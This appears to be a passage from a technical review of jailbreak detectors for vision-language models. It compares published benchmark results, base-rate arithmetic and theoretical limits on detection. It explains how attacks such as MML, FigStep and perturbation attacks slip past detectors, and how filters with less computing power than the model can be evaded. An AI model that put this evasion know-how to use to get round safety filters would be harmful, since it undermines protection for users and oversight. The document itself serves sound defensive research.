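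| GradSafe-Zero | 9.0% | 64.7% | 17.6% | 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 |
| HiddenDetect | 26.5% | 13.5% | 12.4% | 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 |

Flagging inputs at random would catch 1% of attacks at this setting. MirrorCheck caught fewer than that on all three models, and JailGuard did on two. Only GradSafe on Qwen2.5-VL caught more than half. It used so much memory there that it needed four GPUs, while the other detectors ran on one.

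A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at a strict threshold. GradSafe had an AUROC of 0.985 for MML on Qwen2.5-VL but caught 9.5% of those attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Inputs from the same attack method often resemble one another, so their scores can be close together. If nearly all the MML attacks score higher than about 98% of the harmless inputs, a threshold that lets 99% of harmless inputs pass will miss most of the attacks, while a slightly lower threshold will catch nearly all of them.

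Results at Liang and colleagues' usual threshold, a looser one that about 90% of harmless inputs should pass, support this explanation. There they reported F1, which, unlike F2, weights missed attacks and false alarms equally. GradSafe's F1 for MML was 0.947, about what it would be if GradSafe had caught all 400 attacks and raised about 45 false alarms.

HiddenDetect had a respectable AUROC of 0.861 against FC-Attack on CogVLM, but its F1 was 0.009, which corresponds to catching about two of 400 attacks. Most of the attack's flowcharts probably scored higher than the typical harmless input but just below the threshold.

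At strict thresholds, detection rates depend heavily on the choice of harmless inputs, because a few unusual ones determine the threshold. In a set of 400, a 1% false-alarm rate allows only four false alarms. Averaged over five attack methods, GradSafe caught 57% of the attacks on LLaVA when SEED-Bench was the harmless set and 11% when MM-Vet2 was.

### A second comparison with text-only inputs

Hua, Li and colleagues, who published the contrastive-scoring paper at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, tested GradSafe, HiddenDetect and JailGuard on the same versions of LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL. They used a more mixed set of inputs:

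| Source | Harmless inputs | Harmful inputs | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 200 | text only |
| FigTxt | 300 | 350 | text only |
| VizWiz | 450 | none | image and text |
| VAJM | none | 200 | image and text |
| FigStep | none | 150 | image and text |

More than half of the inputs contain no image, and XSTest's unsafe questions are plainly worded. The test therefore measures how well detectors recognize harmful requests in general, and only part of it concerns attacks on images.

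The next table gives the paper's results and adds a last column, which shows what share of alarms would be correct if one input in 100 were harmful and the two error rates stayed the same.

| Detector and model | AUROC | Harmful inputs flagged | Harmless inputs flagged | Correct alarms at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe, LLaVA | 0.754 | 96.9% | 64.9% | 1.5% |
| HiddenDetect, LLaVA | 0.901 | 79.9% | 16.8% | 4.6% |
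| JailGuard, LLaVA | 0.778 | 86.0% | 35.3% | 2.4% |
| GradSafe, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.720 | 85.1% | 44.7% | 1.9% |
| HiddenDetect, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.799 | 85.4% | 37.3% | 2.3% |
| JailGuard, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.440 | 64.1% | 51.9% | 1.2% |

HiddenDetect did best on both models, but on a third model, InternVL3, GradSafe led with an AUROC of 0.802, followed by JailGuard at 0.762 and HiddenDetect at 0.759.

### What the error rates mean when attacks are rare

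On LLaVA, JailGuard flagged 86.0% of the harmful inputs. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs, about 71% of its alarms would be correct. That share would be lower in real traffic, where attacks make up a much smaller fraction of inputs.

Suppose an operator receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. JailGuard flags 86 of the attacks. It also flags 35.3% of the 9,900 harmless inputs, or about 3,495. Of the about 3,581 alarms in total, 2.4% are correct.

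The general formula is

share of correct alarms = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

where p is the share of inputs that are attacks, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. When attacks are rare, the result depends mostly on the ratio of the two rates. JailGuard's ratio is 86.0/35.3, or about 2.4, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by only 2.4. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, about 0.24% of alarms would be correct.

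If one input in 100 is an attack, at least half of a detector's alarms will be correct only if its true positive rate is at least 99 times its false positive rate. A detector that catches 86% of attacks could therefore flag at most about 0.87% of harmless inputs.

A stricter threshold would help only if the detector still caught enough attacks. In Liang and colleagues' test at a 1% false positive rate, GradSafe on Qwen2.5-VL caught 64.7% of attacks, so about 40% of its alarms would be correct. HiddenDetect on LLaVA would miss almost three quarters of the attacks, and 21% of its alarms would be correct. For JailGuard on LLaVA, 0.5% of alarms would be correct, which is lower than the share of attacks in the traffic.

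These calculations assume that real harmless inputs resemble those in the tests. VizWiz consists of ordinary questions about photographs, but XSTest's safe questions were written to sound unsafe. An operator whose users rarely ask questions that sound unsafe might see fewer false alarms.

### Where the two comparisons disagree

The two studies agree that HiddenDetect beats the other two detectors on LLaVA and that JailGuard does poorly on Qwen2.5-VL. They disagree sharply on two other results:

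| Detector and model | Average AUROC, Liang and colleagues | AUROC, Hua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe, LLaVA | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| GradSafe, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| HiddenDetect, LLaVA | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| HiddenDetect, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| JailGuard, LLaVA | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| JailGuard, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The October version of Liang and colleagues' work helps to explain JailGuard's results, because it scored the same attacks against two harmless sets. These are the average AUROCs over five attacks, first with SEED-Bench and then with MM-Vet2:

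| Detector | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.49, 0.44 | 0.58, 0.58 |
| CIDER | 0.45, 0.39 | 0.62, 0.49 | 0.42, 0.41 |
| JailGuard | 0.73, 0.48 | 0.53, 0.42 | 0.74, 0.60 |
| GradSafe-Zero | 0.73, 0.61 | 0.95, 0.94 | 0.75, 0.64 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.87, 0.81 | 0.68, 0.82 | 0.94, 0.82 |

Changing only the harmless inputs lowered JailGuard's score on LLaVA from 0.73 to 0.48. This drop is nearly as large as the gap between the two studies' scores, 0.78 and 0.48. MM-Vet2 includes open-ended tasks, such as writing code to reproduce a figure, whose answers may vary enough to look like signs of an attack. Hua and colleagues used neither SEED-Bench nor MM-Vet2 in their main test, so the experiment shows that the choice of harmless inputs can cause a gap of about this size, but not that it caused the gap between the two studies.

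The text-only inputs are a more likely cause of the gap for GradSafe on Qwen2.5-VL than the harmless questions about images, since switching between the two sets of image questions changed GradSafe's score by only 0.01. Liang and colleagues compared image attacks with harmless image inputs. Hua and colleagues ranked both formats together, so they also compared image attacks with harmless text.

A detector can separate attacks from harmless inputs perfectly within each format and still do badly when the formats are mixed. Suppose that text attacks score 0.6 and harmless text 0.4, while image attacks score 0.3 and harmless images 0.1. The AUROC is 1 within each format. In the mixture, every image attack scores lower than every harmless text, so the AUROC falls to 0.75 if all four groups are the same size. Neither study tested whether this happened to GradSafe, but its actual AUROC of 0.72 is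 close to the one in this invented example.

The two main tests also differ in their attacks, and VAJM is the only attack method they share. HiddenDetect's developers tested it on XSTest, FigTxt and FigStep, which supply 700 of the 900 harmful inputs in Hua and colleagues' test. This may help to explain why HiddenDetect scored higher in that test than in Liang and colleagues' comparison.

In the contrastive-scoring paper, the ranking of HiddenDetect and GradSafe also changed with the test set. HiddenDetect won the main test by 0.901 to 0.754. But GradSafe won on LLaVA by 0.851 to 0.805 when the harmless set was MM-Vet2 and the attacks came from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailbreakV-28K (a collection of image and text jailbreaks).

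Settings may explain some of the remaining differences. Both studies ran HiddenDetect on layers 16 to 29 of LLaVA. On Qwen2.5-VL, Hua and colleagues used layers 22 to 26, while Liang and colleagues used only layer 24 and also used a single layer on CogVLM. HiddenDetect's area formula gives zero for a single layer, so Liang and colleagues must have scored these two models slightly differently.

Researchers who propose a new detector benefit when existing detectors score badly, and they may put less effort into tuning them. But this incentive can't easily explain why the studies disagree about which existing detector is better. It also makes GradSafe's high score on Qwen2.5-VL more credible, since Liang and colleagues had no reason to favor a competitor.

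### MMJ-Bench's results for JailGuard and CIDER

*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how many attacks still worked with a detector in place. It tested six open vision-language models with harmful queries from HarmBench. If the detector flagged an input, the model refused to answer. Otherwise it answered as usual, and a trained classifier judged whether the answer was harmful.

The table gives the average attack success rate over the six models. The three VAJM rows differ in how much the attacker may change each pixel value.

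| Attack | No detector | JailGuard | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 25.1% | 12.0% | not tested |
| MM-SafetyBench | 22.2% | 11.7% | not tested |
| HADES | 26.4% | 16.3% | not tested |
| VAJM, up to 16 levels | 36.5% | 24.1% | 4.3% |
| VAJM, up to 64 levels | 36.6% | 26.5% | 12.0% |
| VAJM, no limit | 39.8% | 25.9% | 2.8% |
| ImgJP | 42.1% | 20.8% | 2.7% |
| AttackVLM | 38.1% | 19.6% | not tested |

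JailGuard reduced attack success by about two fifths overall. Weng and colleagues rank it as the least effective of the four defenses they tested. Like CIDER's developers, they suggest this is because it depends on the models' safety training. CIDER blocked most of the perturbation attacks, but Weng and colleagues tested it only on the kind of attack it was designed for.

The comparison isn't entirely even. Weng and colleagues used random rotation as JailGuard's only mutator, not the combination its developers later recommended, because rotation had worked best in an earlier version of the JailGuard paper. The two detectors may also have been tested on different numbers of queries. CIDER's published rates are consistent with 160 queries, the number in its developers' main test, while JailGuard's are consistent with the full 200.

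CIDER protected some models much better than others. On LLaVA-1.5, whose encoders it uses, it reduced the success rate of all three versions of VAJM to zero. On the larger MiniGPT-4, the VAJM version limited to 64 levels still succeeded 30.6% of the time, compared with 44% without a detector. This supports the suspicion that CIDER works best for the model whose encoders it uses.

An attack can fail for reasons other than a defense or the model's safety training. FigStep often failed on InstructBLIP because the model merely repeated the text in the image. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Without any defense, FigStep succeeded on LLaVA-1.5 in 84% of cases according to GPT-4 but in 50.5% according to the classifier. Weng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 counted harmful descriptions of the image as successes even when the model hadn't answered the request.

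Both detectors made the models less useful. These are the models' scores on MM-Vet:

| Model | No detector | JailGuard | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| MiniGPT-4, 7B | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| MiniGPT-4, 13B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

JailGuard lowered the score by an average of 38% across the models, and CIDER lowered it by 36%, a little more than the 30% that CIDER's developers found. Weng and colleagues attribute the losses to clean inputs that the detectors mistook for jailbreaks. The two defenses in their study that don't detect attacks mostly avoided this loss. One of them, fine-tuning on a set of safety examples called VLGuard, stopped every attack on both versions of LLaVA without lowering their MM-Vet scores. It did little for Qwen-VL, where FigStep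 still succeeded 33% of the time.

JailGuard barely reduced the usefulness of the two LLaVA models, but it also gave them little protection. On LLaVA-1.5, for example, it lowered the success rate of VAJM with a limit of 16 levels only from 58.5% to 47%. It probably flagged few attacks and few harmless inputs. But in Hua and colleagues' test, JailGuard flagged 35.3% of the harmless inputs on LLaVA-1.6, so an operator can't expect a false alarm rate from one study to hold with other mutators and other users' questions.

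## Mathematical limits on a fixed detection score

On LLaVA, GradSafe ranked one attack above harmless inputs almost perfectly but tended to rank another below them. This can happen because a detector reduces each input to one number, and the best way to do so depends on which attacks arrive.

### The best possible test

Let p(x | attack) be the probability that an attacker sends the input x, and p(x | benign) the probability that an ordinary user sends it. Their ratio is the likelihood ratio:

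Λ(x) = p(x | attack) / p(x | benign)

In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that flagging an input when the likelihood ratio Λ(x) exceeds a threshold η catches at least as many attacks as any other test with the same false positive rate. The operator chooses η to give the desired false positive rate. If many inputs have a ratio of exactly η, the test may need to flag a random share of them to reach that rate.

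The false positive rate works like a budget. Flagging the input x costs p(x | benign) in false alarms and gains p(x | attack) in detected attacks, so the best test starts with the inputs that offer the largest gain for their cost. Here are invented figures for two attack methods, one that adds gibberish and one that draws the request as an image:

| Kind of input | Share of benign inputs | Share of gibberish attacks | Ratio | Share of image attacks | Ratio |
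|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable text | 1% | 90% | 90 | 1% | 1 |
| Picture of text | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 90% | 10 |
| Anything else | 90% | 9% | 0.1 | 9% | 0.1 |

The best test for gibberish attacks flags unreadable text first. With a false positive rate of 1%, it catches 90% of gibberish attacks but only 1% of image attacks, for which the best test would flag pictures of text first.

A score is optimal if it ranks inputs in the same order as Λ(x), even if its values differ, because the operator can adjust the threshold. A fixed rule is therefore optimal against an attack only if its score rises with that attack's likelihood ratio. Such a score also has the highest possible AUROC, since it achieves the highest true positive rate at every false positive rate.

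Hua and colleagues apply this result to jailbreak detection. They point out that a detector built only from benign inputs can estimate p(x | benign) but not p(x | attack), so it measures how unusual an input is rather than how likely it is to be an attack. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also defend the likelihood ratio as a principled method, not just a fix for detectors that flag improbable inputs. A hand-crafted heuristic replaces the missing p(x | attack) with an assumption. JailGuard's designers, for example, assumed that attacks produce unstable answers much more often than harmless inputs do.

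Hua and colleagues' own detectors use both benign and harmful examples. One subtracts an input's distance to its 50th-nearest harmful example from its distance to its 50th-nearest benign example. They present this difference as a stand-in for the likelihood ratio, but the two can rank inputs differently. Suppose one input is 0.2 from the benign examples and 0.1 from the harmful ones, and another is 1.0 and 0.8 away. The second has the larger difference, 0.2 compared with 0.1. But under their method of estimating probabilities from distances, the likelihood ratio depends on the quotient, which is larger for the first input, at 2 compared with 1.25. The score may still work well in practice, but the Neyman–Pearson result doesn't guarantee that it is optimal.

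A score learned from examples also depends on which attacks those examples cover. Hua and colleagues tested their detectors on conversations that become harmful over several turns. Accuracy was 11.2% when the training examples included no such conversations, and much higher when they included five to ten.

### Two attacks on opposite sides

Suppose a rule flags inputs with high scores. Benign inputs' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Attack A's scores have mean 2 and attack B's have mean −2, both with variance 1.

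The difference between a random attack A score and a random benign score has mean 2 and variance 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC on A = Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. By symmetry, the AUROC on B is about 0.08. If half of the attacks are of each type, the overall AUROC is 0.50, as for random guessing, although the score separates each attack from benign inputs well.

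The likelihood ratios show what went wrong:

Λ for A = exp(2x − 2)

Λ for B = exp(−2x − 2)

The first ratio rises with x and the second falls, so no single ranking is optimal for both attacks. For an equal mixture of the attacks, the ratio is the average of the two and rises with |x|, so |x| is the best score for the mixture.

The AUROC for |x| is the probability that an attack score X is further from zero than a benign score Z, which happens exactly when X − Z and X + Z have the same sign. For attack A, the two are independent and each is positive with probability 0.921, so the AUROC is 0.921² + 0.079² ≈ 0.855. The AUROC for attack B is the same.

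| Score | AUROC on A | AUROC on B | AUROC on the mixture | A caught at a 5% false positive rate | B caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 64% | 0.01% |
| −x | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.01% | 64% |
| \|x\| | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 52% | 52% |

Covering both attacks somewhat reduces accuracy on each, because the operator has to divide the permitted false alarms between high and low scores. How worthwhile this is depends on the mix of attacks. x has the higher AUROC only if more than 92% of the attacks are of type A.

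Now suppose harmless inputs arrive from a new source, and their scores have mean 2 and variance 1, exactly the same distribution as attack A. Against these inputs, every score computed from x alone has an AUROC of 0.50 on attack A. At the threshold that gave a 5% false positive rate, |x| would flag 52% of the new harmless inputs. Raising the threshold could reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more attacks. It would have to measure something else about the input to separate the two groups. This example is an extreme case of benign shift, which researchers have measured in real detectors.

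### Every score misses some distributions

The example used a rule chosen for one attack. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the problem remains even when the designer knows the benign distribution perfectly. Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing inputs that come from a different source than expected.

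Let P be the distribution of benign inputs and φ any score, which may use complete knowledge of P. The theorem assumes that, for a set of score values with positive probability, inputs with the same score still vary. Under this assumption, there are distributions Q, different from P, for which the detection rate equals the false positive rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.50.

The proof keeps the distribution of scores the same and moves probability between inputs that share a score. Suppose a rule gives photographs a and b a score of 1, and photographs c and d a score of 2. Benign users send each photograph 25% of the time. Another source sends only a and c, each 50% of the time. Both sources produce each score half of the time, so the scores can't be used to distinguish the two sources.

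Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath illustrate this with points in a plane whose two coordinates each follow a standard normal distribution. The score is the logarithm of a point's probability density, which depends only on its distance from the center. They flip the sign of the second coordinate for all points in the upper-left and lower-right quarters. This empties those quarters but doesn't change any point's distance from the center, so the distribution of scores stays the same.

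The theorem concerns decisions about one input at a time. Anyone who looked at several hundred points together would notice the empty quarters.

A second theorem in the same work shows that every test has a positive probability of error if a source sometimes produces inputs that could also come from P. This applies to a jailbreak only if a harmless user might send the same input, which is much more plausible for a short role-play prompt than for an image with optimized pixels.

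### A reversed ranking can have another cause

Not every reversed ranking is evidence of a limit of this kind. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath trained a model on pictures of clothing and flagged images that received a low probability. On handwritten digits, this rule had an AUROC of 0.097 because the model assigned higher probabilities to the digits than to the clothing.

They attribute such failures to errors in the model's probabilities. Even an endless collection of clothing pictures would presumably never contain a handwritten digit, so an accurate model should give digits a probability of zero, and the rule would work perfectly. They can't test that assumption directly, but they showed that the same type of model can separate the two sets. When they also trained it to give digits a low probability, the AUROC rose to 1.000 and the model still predicted clothing almost as well as before.

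That training used examples of the images the detector had to recognize, so it doesn't show that the model would handle a third kind of image. But it does show that a ranking can be reversed because of a poor estimate, even when the rule itself could work. GradSafe's reversal on UMK could come from a poor estimate or from an unworkable rule, and its AUROC alone isn't enough to tell which.

### When benign examples are enough

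Fang, Li and colleagues studied detectors that learn only from benign data in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of their 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the performance of the best detector in a given family as the number of benign examples grows. A single bound on the average shortfall must hold for every combination of benign and anomalous distributions considered. A hand-made rule is a special case, since an algorithm can ignore the examples and always return the same detector.

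They measured error in two ways. Risk is the average cost of wrong decisions, and AUC is another name for AUROC. Their main negative results are:

| Distributions considered | Measure | Assumptions about the family of detectors | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | risk | at least two detectors divide normal from anomalous inputs differently | not learnable |
| All | AUC | two scores rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders | not learnable |
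| Only those where normal and anomalous inputs never overlap | risk | for every input, some detector flags it; the family has limited flexibility; there is no upper limit on how many inputs a detector can accept | not learnable |
| Only those where normal and anomalous inputs never overlap | AUC | for every input, some score ranks it as the most anomalous; the family has limited flexibility; there are enough possible inputs | not learnable |

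"Limited flexibility" here means a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension of a family of yes-or-no rules is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can divide in every possible way. In the last row, each rule compares two inputs' scores. If the VC dimension of these rules is d, the theorem requires at least (28d + 14) · log(14d + 7) possible inputs. If d is 10 and the logarithm is natural, this minimum is about 1,500, far fewer than the number of possible images.

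If benign users and attackers sometimes send the same input, the best decision about that input depends on how common attacks are. Accepting it may be best if attacks are rare, but flagging it may be best if they are common. The benign training examples look the same in both situations, so an algorithm that learns only from them can't adapt its decision.

If attacks and benign inputs do not overlap, a perfect division between them exists, but a limited number of benign examples may not be enough to find it. An input missing from those examples could be an attack or a benign input that nobody has collected yet.

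Fang and colleagues also prove positive results, including one for detectors that only have to separate normal from anomalous inputs. Suppose that the number of possible inputs is finite, that normal and anomalous inputs don't overlap, and that the family of detectors includes one that accepts everything and, for each input, at least one that flags it. Detection is then learnable under risk exactly when the family contains every possible detector, except possibly the one that flags everything. Digital images meet the first condition, although there are 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible color images of 224 by 224 pixels. But the result concerns learning from ever more examples, so it offers little assurance to an operator who has a few hundred.

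Another positive result applies when there are finitely many benign distributions and the input space is bounded. Detection is then learnable under risk exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. The condition requires that, for each benign distribution and any margin, however small, one detector comes within that margin of both the family's lowest error on benign inputs and its lowest error on every anomaly distribution that could accompany them. For jailbreaks, one rule would have to do nearly as well as possible on every attack without raising needless false alarms. Attacks A and B show how hard this is, because their scores overlap with those of benign inputs.

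Several of the negative results depend on requiring one bound for every case. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that they become positive under a weaker, non-uniform form of learnability. An operator would still need to know how many examples are enough for the attacks they face.

### Detecting small perturbations is nearly as hard as resisting them

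Perturbation attacks are a separate difficulty because the attacker can search among all small changes to an image for one that evades the detector. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) studied this problem for classifiers, which assign each input a label such as "dog" or "bus". An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it.

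In his setting, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε on an image if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector can build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance ε/2 and has no higher error rate. The construction has two steps:

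1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within distance ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and use that image's label.

If the detector is robust on an image, the search always succeeds, because the original is within ε/2 of the altered image and the detector accepts the original. The search may find a different image, but that image must be within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original. The detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance, so the label is correct.

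For example, images could lie on a line, with an original photograph of a dog at 0 and an ε of 4. The detector labels everything from −1 to 1 as a dog and rejects everything else within 4 of the original. An attacker moves the photograph to 2, where the detector rejects it. A search from 0 to 4 finds accepted images only between 0 and 1, all labeled "dog".

The search can take an impractical amount of computing, so the construction doesn't produce a usable classifier. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. He also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, again with an impractical search.

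Researchers can use the theorem to check whether a published detection result is plausible. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attack at a distance where the best known classifier reached 30%. The results were this high mainly because most of the developers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, not on attackers who adapted to them.

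CIDER's published detection rates have the same weakness. However, the theorem doesn't transfer directly to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak detector checks requests rather than labels. The theorem also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for adversarial patches, which are small altered regions of an image, doesn't meet this requirement. For a request redrawn as a flowchart, there is no obvious way to measure the size of the change.

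### Filters with less computing power than the model

In 2025, Ball and colleagues proved a different kind of limit for filters that screen prompts from outside the model. Under cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. Roughly, the attacker disguises the request in a way that the model can undo but the filter can't, because the filter has less computing power.

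The result shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that every deployed model is one of them. It is also limited to filters that don't look inside the model, so it doesn't directly cover GradSafe or HiddenDetect.

### Attackers face constraints too

These theorems rule out guarantees against all attacks or, in Ball and colleagues' case, for all models, but a detector may still perform well against the attacks that operators receive. The distributions that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath construct need not contain any jailbreaks. In the example with four photographs, the undetectable source sends only photographs that benign users also send. A real attacker needs an input that evades the detector and makes the model answer a harmful request, and such inputs may be rare.

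A good rule would measure something that attackers can't change without weakening the attack. Perplexity seemed to have this property until later optimizers produced readable attacks that worked. The theorems can't show which measures will keep this property, because that depends on the models and the attackers' methods.

The limits apply equally to learned and hand-made scores. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's result holds for any score that gives the same value to different inputs, whether a person designed it or a program fitted it to data. A learned score can do better than a hand-made one only if its training examples or built-in assumptions happen to suit the attacks that arrive, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

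## Experiments that replace the hand-made rule with a learned one

Training can change both the features a detector measures and the way it turns them into a score. Replacing one hand-made part at a time with a learned one and rerunning the same attacks can show which part limited the detector. Liang and colleagues did this with Learning to Detect, the detector they proposed and compared with five hand-made ones. Other researchers have trained detectors differently, some with examples of jailbreaks and some without.

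### How Learning to Detect works

Like HiddenDetect, Learning to Detect reads the hidden state of the prompt's last token at each layer. Instead of comparing it with refusal words, it applies a linear classifier, which estimates the probability that the input is unsafe:

C(e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · e + b)))

where e is the hidden state, and w and b are parameters that training sets separately for each layer.

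Liang and colleagues trained the classifiers on 100 pairs of safe and plainly harmful inputs and checked them on another 100. The safe questions came from GQA, a collection of questions about images, and the harmful requests from AdvBench. An image generator drew matching pictures for both, so the classifiers couldn't simply learn to tell generated pictures from real ones. None of the inputs were jailbreaks. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

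L = −(1/N) · Σ [y · log C(e) + (1 − y) · log(1 − C(e))]

where N is the number of inputs and y is 1 for a harmful input and 0 for a safe one. A harmful input adds 0.11 to the sum if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the classifier gives it 0.1.

The detector keeps only the layers whose classifiers reached at least 90% accuracy on the validation inputs. Their probabilities form a list S, with one number per layer. An autoencoder, a small neural network, compresses this list into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Liang and colleagues trained it on 320 safe inputs, so it learned to rebuild the kinds of lists that safe inputs produce. If Ŝ is the rebuilt list, the score is the squared error

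δ = Σ (Ŝₗ − Sₗ)², summed over the layers kept

and the detector flags the input if δ exceeds a threshold.

Here is an example with invented probabilities for four layers:

| Layer | Safe question | Rebuilt | Jailbreak | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The safe question scores 0.0004 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0 ≈ 0.03, and the jailbreak scores 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.58. The actual threshold for LLaVA was 0.253, so the detector would flag only the jailbreak.

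The error grows whenever a list's probabilities are unusually high or low. In practice, attacks mostly deviated in one direction, with average probabilities higher than those of safe inputs but lower than those of plain harmful requests. The attacks therefore weakened the signs of harm in the hidden states without removing them.

### Results on attacks it had not seen

Learning to Detect had an average AUROC of 0.982 on LLaVA, 0.984 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.971 on CogVLM over the same six attacks. Its lowest score was 0.880, on the MML attack with CogVLM. On the UMK attack with LLaVA, where GradSafe had ranked almost every attack below the harmless inputs, it scored 0.976. The averages changed by less than 0.001 in the larger run.

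Learning to Detect had a much smaller advantage over the best hand-made rule on Qwen2.5-VL, where GradSafe reached 0.941. At a false positive rate of 1%, Learning to Detect caught 76% of the attacks on that model, compared with GradSafe's 65%. At the same false positive rate, it caught 72% on CogVLM but only 49% on LLaVA.

### Features or scoring?

Two of the ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component, test the claim that hand-made rules reduce accuracy. In one, Liang and colleagues kept the autoencoder but gave it HiddenDetect's features, the similarities to refusal words. In the other, they kept the trained classifiers but replaced the autoencoder with a rule that flags an input if the probability at any layer exceeds the 95th percentile for harmless inputs at that layer.

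| Features | Scoring | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| refusal words | hand-made (HiddenDetect itself) | 0.823 on LLaVA |
| refusal words | autoencoder | 0.811 |
| trained classifiers | hand-made thresholds | 0.857 to 0.875, depending on the model |
| trained classifiers | autoencoder | 0.982 on LLaVA |

Liang and colleagues compare the 0.811 with the full method's score of 0.982, which matches their average for LLaVA. If the 0.811 is also for LLaVA, training the scoring step alone brought no improvement over HiddenDetect. The main limit would then be the refusal-word features, which a better way of combining them couldn't fix.

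The autoencoder may work better with the trained classifiers because they give nearly all clearly safe inputs a probability close to 0. Different kinds of safe input then look alike, so an attack is easier to recognize as unusual. Performance fell most in a third ablation, where the autoencoder received the raw hidden states. This fits the explanation, since raw hidden states also vary with topic and wording.

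In the comparison of features, the classifiers learned from 200 labeled inputs, while HiddenDetect's designers used 12 to choose its layers. Some of the gain could therefore come from the additional examples rather than from having a program choose the features.

The per-layer thresholds are also a weak example of hand-made scoring. Each layer would flag 5% of harmless inputs, and the rule flags an input if any layer does. With 30 independent layers, the rule would flag 79% of harmless inputs. Real layers mostly flag the same inputs, so the actual rate would be lower, but still above 5%. If the AUROC was computed from these yes-or-no decisions, it is the average of the true positive rate and the share of harmless inputs that pass. A rule that caught every attack and flagged 27% of harmless inputs would then score 0.865, which is within the published range.

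Liang and colleagues argue that thresholds fail because safe and attacked inputs overlap by more than 40% at the average layer. They measure the overlap between the highest safe value and the lowest attacked value, so a single unusual input can widen it considerably. Averaging the probabilities over all layers might work well, because attacks score higher on average, but the ablations don't test that rule. They show that one crude combination performs worse than an autoencoder, which doesn't establish that every hand-made combination would.

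### Why GradSafe wins on MML

MML is the one attack on which GradSafe outperformed Learning to Detect on all three models:

| Model | AUROC, Learning to Detect | AUROC, GradSafe | Caught at a 1% false positive rate, Learning to Detect | Caught at a 1% false positive rate, GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.965 | 0.990 | 0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.925 | 0.985 | 0% | 9.5% |
| CogVLM | 0.880 | 1.000 | 0% | 100% |

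To find out why, Liang and colleagues examined two LLaVA inputs that the detector ranked in the wrong order. The attack shows a title in mirror writing and supplies its words in scrambled order. Its prompt, framed as work on a video game, is a request to reconstruct the title and write matching content. The harmless input, from MM-Vet2, is a figure with a request for Python code that would produce a similar one.

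They suggest that the puzzle makes the attack's hidden states look less unsafe, while the harmless coding task gets a higher score because it is unlike the safe training inputs. One pair of examples can't establish this explanation, but the other results are consistent with it. At the developers' usual, looser threshold, the detector's F1 for MML on LLaVA was 0.955, consistent with catching nearly every attack. Most MML attacks must therefore score above the typical harmless input but below a small group of unusual harmless inputs.

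A change in training moved this weakness elsewhere. Liang and colleagues trained a version of the autoencoder that also had to rebuild plain harmful inputs badly, by minimizing

safe error + 0.1 · max(0, 2 − harmful error)

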